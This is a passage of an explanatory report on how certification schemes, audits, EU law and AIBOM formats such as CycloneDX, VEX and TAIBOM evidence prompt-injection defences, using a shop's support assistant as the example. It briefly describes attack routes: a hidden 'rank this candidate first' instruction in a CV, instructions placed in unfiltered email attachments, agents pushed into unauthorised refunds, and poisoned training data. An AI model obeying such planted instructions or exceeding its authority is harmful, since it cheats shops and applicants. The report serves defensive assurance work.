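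AIUC-1 is less demanding about the filter itself. In a copy of its evidence list, myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering* lists input filtering as optional, with a check every 12 months. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the filter's rules, thresholds and settings, and a report on its false positives and missed attacks is only supplementary. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so its current list may differ. Under these terms, an assistant with no input filter could earn the certificate if it did well enough in the tests. That may be reasonable, because the shop cares most about results. But the certificate then doesn't confirm the filter entry in an AIBOM.

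AIUC-1 is better suited to checking permission limits. AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent attempting an unauthorised refund. The evidence is the settings that authorise each tool, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. A shop could check the €50 refund limit in almost the same way.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, compares the scheme's incentives to those behind credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. The supplier chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data flows. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also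 helps the supplier fix gaps before testing, so it may end up testing its own advice.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. This financial risk is a better safeguard than an auditor's reputation alone, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods can create false confidence. Comparing successful attacks on certified and uncertified agents would give the best evidence of the scheme's reliability, but no such comparison seems to be public, and the scheme is probably too young for one.

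A certificate can still be useful to the shop. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An accredited certification body, normally paid by the organisation, examines matters such as responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which sets the rules for certification bodies, classes this as third-party assessment. The rules cover follow-up audits, recertification, and the suspension and withdrawal of certificates. Follow-up audits usually take place every year and recertification every three years.

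Unlike AIUC, these certification bodies answer to an outside accreditor, but they don't test the product by attacking it. The support company could have an excellent procedure for approving filters and still approve a weak one. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that someone at the company is responsible for reviewing the filter, but poor evidence that the filter works. The same is true of SOC 2, a common audit of a service company's general controls. Zeltser notes that it does not cover prompt injection.

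AIUC itself distinguishes certification, which shows that stated criteria are met, from an assessment of whether the controls work in a particular deployment. It recommends that banks treat a supplier's certificates as one input and then examine the system as they have configured it. A shop could do the same on a smaller scale by testing the two or three connections it has added.

### Auditors for six US companies

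The largest US developers are about to hire outside auditors too. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

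The auditors will assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. These controls cover a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Prompt injection isn't listed, although it can make an agent enter a system it shouldn't.

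Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Reuters reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to hire the auditors. Some auditors may therefore start work before anyone has decided what they should measure. They will report to a board committee at the company that hired them, so the support company may never see the findings on the model it rents, and the shop is even less likely to see them.

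Each company also chooses its own auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this creates a conflict of interest, and that governments should instead require liability insurance, so that insurers lose their own money if they misjudge the risk. This gives insurers a reason to look for weak controls, but they usually set prices from records of past losses, and those records are short for AI agents.

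### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's binding security rules apply mostly to systems it classifies as high-risk. An assistant that answers shoppers' emails probably isn't one. If the company adapted it to rank job applicants, it would have to meet the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, because recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk areas. An applicant could try to manipulate the ranking by hiding the words "rank this candidate first" in white text in a CV.

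Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The protection should suit the risks. The article lists data and model poisoning, model evasion, model flaws and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention prompt injection, though the instruction in the CV seems to fall under the general duty. It also sets no maximum attack success rate.

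The supplier must also write technical documentation. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, this documentation must demonstrate compliance and give authorities and outside assessors enough information to judge it. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The Act's Annex IV requires the documentation to include the cybersecurity measures, the testing procedures and metrics, and signed and dated test reports. These provide much of the evidence missing from the G7's security controls element. The documentation isn't public, but the Act also requires instructions for customers that state the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity.

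None of these duties applies yet. Amendments to the AI Act delayed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU product-safety law.

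Even after those dates, the supplier of the recruitment tool may assess its own tool, because the Act prescribes an internal check for most stand-alone high-risk systems. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition. Under the European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), a biometric supplier that has applied the EU's harmonised standards can choose between self-assessment and an outside assessment. If those standards don't exist, it must use an outside assessment.

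For AI in regulated products, the assessment procedure depends on the law that covers the product. A manufacturer may do its own assessment only if that law allows it and the manufacturer has applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Adding AI to a product does not by itself require an outside assessment. If a system needs an outside assessment and the Commission's AI Office supervises it, the Commission is responsible for carrying out the assessment before the system goes on sale.

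An AI system can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on products with digital elements. If a supplier's declaration under that law covers the relevant requirements, the EU treats the system as complying with that part of Article 15.

The 2026 amendments to the Act ban systems that could foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the supplier has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The explanatory text gives prompt guardrails, refusal training and content filters as examples. Under that text, such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the misuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. An entry recording only that a system has an output filter could not satisfy that test. The Act has no equally explicit test for prompt-injection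 filters.

### How much should a supplier disclose?

A certifier or regulator can examine details that the company would never publish. But the AIBOM is for customers, and a more precise one may be more useful to a thief who obtains a copy.

AIUC-1 tells suppliers to limit public disclosure of their systems' configurations, training data and performance metrics, but the G7 list has an element for security metrics. A supplier that follows both would have to leave that element out of any public AIBOM or send the figures to customers privately.

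Opponents of secrecy can cite the long-standing cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Outsiders can then examine the system and find weaknesses before criminals do. But a filter has no equivalent of the key, and an attacker who has a copy of the filter and knows its threshold can test attacks on it in private.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for test results. A thief gains little from learning that the filter blocked 94% of attacks on 2 November, but the figure is one of the most useful facts for a buyer. AIUC-1's advice to limit the disclosure of performance metrics therefore seems too broad. The hardest case is a known gap, such as attachments bypassing the filter. The shop needs to know about it, but a thief who found out would know where to put the instructions.

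The company can resolve much of this conflict by giving different readers different amounts of detail.

| Reader | What the company provides |
|---|---|
| The public | The names of the controls, the main test results, the tester, the test date and the expiry date |
| Customers, under a confidentiality agreement | The full test record, the channels covered, the refund limit, known gaps and changes since the test |
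| Assessors | The filter's code and threshold, the hidden instructions, the logs and the test attacks |

CycloneDX files can follow this structure. CycloneDX's *Evidence Management* explains that a supplier can keep declarations and evidence in separate files and restrict access to the evidence. If the public file includes a hash of the customers' file, the company can't quietly give different shops different test records. An assessor who has seen everything can also confirm that the shorter versions aren't misleading.

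A US rule on connected vehicles offers a partial precedent. According to Morgan Lewis, the Commerce Department first proposed that manufacturers file a bill of materials every year. After objections that the information was sensitive, the final rule instead required manufacturers to certify that they had examined their supply chains and to give the department supporting records on request.

A thief could open a small shop and become a customer, so confidentiality agreements offer limited protection, and the company should assume that the customers' file will eventually leak. Before it discloses in that file that email attachments are unfiltered, it should have a person approving refunds requested in those emails.

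### When an entry goes out of date

Suppose an assessor checks every entry on 1 December and finds no mistakes. Any of the events below could later make an entry untrue or misleading, even if no new version of the filter is released.

| Event | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The company edits the assistant's hidden instructions | The attack success rate for the whole assistant | The test of the whole system |
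| It raises the filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 | The detection and false-positive rates | The fixed test of the filter |
| The developer of the rented model replaces it under the same name | Claims about the model's training and resistance | The test of the whole system, including the adaptive attacks |
| A shop connects a translation service | The claim that the filter sees what the model sees | Attacks through the new connection |
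| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | The conclusion that the filter is good enough | A test with the new attack |

No single party sees all of these events. The company knows about its own instructions and threshold, but only the model's developer may know that the model has changed, and only the shop knows what it has connected. If a contract requires only the company to report changes, at least two of the five would go unreported. AIUC recommends that banks contractually require their suppliers to notify them of changes. For high-risk systems, the EU requires the supplier and the companies that provide its models or tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs.

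AIUC proposes a long list of changes that should trigger a fresh assessment, including all five events in the table. It generally prefers to repeat only the affected tests if the supplier can show that the rest of the system hasn't changed. This makes frequent testing affordable. For example, a new threshold doesn't affect the refund limit, so nobody needs to retest the payment software.

The size of a change is a less reliable trigger. Under AIUC-1, suppliers define which changes need formal approval. Examples include a different model, a major edit to the hidden instructions, the removal of a guardrail, and a change of about 10% in test performance. Suppose an update lowers the filter's detection rate from 94% to 85%. The rate falls by less than 10%, but the share of attacks that get through rises two and a half times, from 6% to 15%. A trigger based on missed attacks would catch this.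 AIUC-1 also calls for tests before such changes go live, but the supplier runs them itself.

An expiry date helps catch changes that nobody reports. In the company's CycloneDX file, the test result expires after three months. If a change breaks the filter on a random day and the next scheduled test is sure to detect it, the fault goes undetected for about 45 days on average with quarterly tests and six months with annual ones. A shop's software should treat an expired result as missing evidence, not as proof that the filter has failed. The company should have to repeat the test to extend the date.

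A new attack needs a faster response. Suppose a researcher reports on 10 January that a certain phrasing gets past the filter in 30 of 50 attempts. The November result is still accurate, because the filter did block 940 of those 1,000 attacks, but a reader can now infer less from it. The company should add the report to its file as counter-evidence that day, and the assessor should lower the confidence score. AIUC suggests that each assessment record have a status, such as approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. If the status is "suspended", the shop's software could send every refund to an employee until the company has improved and retested the filter.

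The company has a motive to leave out counter-evidence, so the shop's contract could set a deadline for adding it. Outside researchers could also publish signed findings in separate files that refer to the company's AIBOM.

### A precedent in vulnerability reports

Software suppliers already declare some controls in a machine-readable form. A product can contain a flawed library without being open to attack, and its supplier can explain this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which gives the product's status for one flaw: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that chooses "not affected" can select a standard reason, such as "inline mitigations already exist", which means that the product contains the flawed code but has a built-in protection that stops attackers from exploiting it.

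That reason is valid only if attackers can't get around the protection, users can't configure it or switch it off, and it completely prevents exploitation, at least by the known methods. A filter that misses 6% of attacks doesn't qualify. The refund limit might qualify for the specific threat of an injected demand for more than €50, provided that the shop can't change the limit.

VEX also ties each declaration to a named flaw and a particular product, and a supplier can update the statement without reissuing the SBOM. An AIBOM could copy both features. Instead of "prompt-injection controls: yes", the company could publish a dated statement for each known technique, such as instructions in white text or in attached invoices, and revise it as attackers adapt. Readers would then know which attacks the company had considered. But there is no complete catalogue of prompt-injection techniques,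 so the statements would still leave out attacks that nobody had described. VEX statements are also usually self-declared, and a supplier can give "inline mitigations already exist" as a reason without having to prove it.

### Carrying statements from components to systems

The support assistant also depends on claims about parts that other companies made. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep signed statements attached to those parts as they become a finished system. Someone signs a record of each training dataset, with its hash, source and licence. The record of the training run links the datasets and training code to the resulting weights, which also have a signed hash. A configuration record connects the weights to the software that runs the model. An assessor can follow these links from the finished assistant back to the original data, checking every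 signature and hash.

The method would expose a company that swapped the weights after training. It would also help when someone discovers a flaw in a training library, because the links show which models depend on it. It is less useful against poisoned data, because if an attacker corrupted a dataset before anyone signed it, the hash will match the corrupted version. Safronov and colleagues similarly warn that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure". "Trusted" means that the parts meet the conditions of a trust model, which assumes honest data providers and a secure signing system.

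A supplier can include hashes and signatures in a CycloneDX file, so Safronov and colleagues overstate TAIBOM's difference from the other formats when they say that SPDX and CycloneDX don't create cryptographic links between AI components and the information about them. TAIBOM's advantage is that it makes these links a standard part of every record. The evidence for TAIBOM is limited, because the paper compares the formats' features across four uses and doesn't measure how well TAIBOM works in a real supply chain. For very large datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing samples, which could miss a small alteration.

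A statement about a component's origin can also apply to the whole system. If a model's weights came from a certain dataset, an assistant that uses them depends on that dataset too. Statements about resistance to attack can't be carried over, because fine-tuning the model or adding a translation service can invalidate the results of a test on the original model. The company can cite the developer's test as background, but the assistant needs its own test.

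Warnings about problems should also pass up the chain. If the developer learns that one of its datasets was poisoned, every model trained on it is suspect, and so is every product that uses those models. The links would show the developer which records are affected, but TAIBOM doesn't yet have a procedure for withdrawing the signed statements. Safronov and colleagues leave that for future work. Until there is one, each statement should have an expiry date so that it lapses even if nobody withdraws it.
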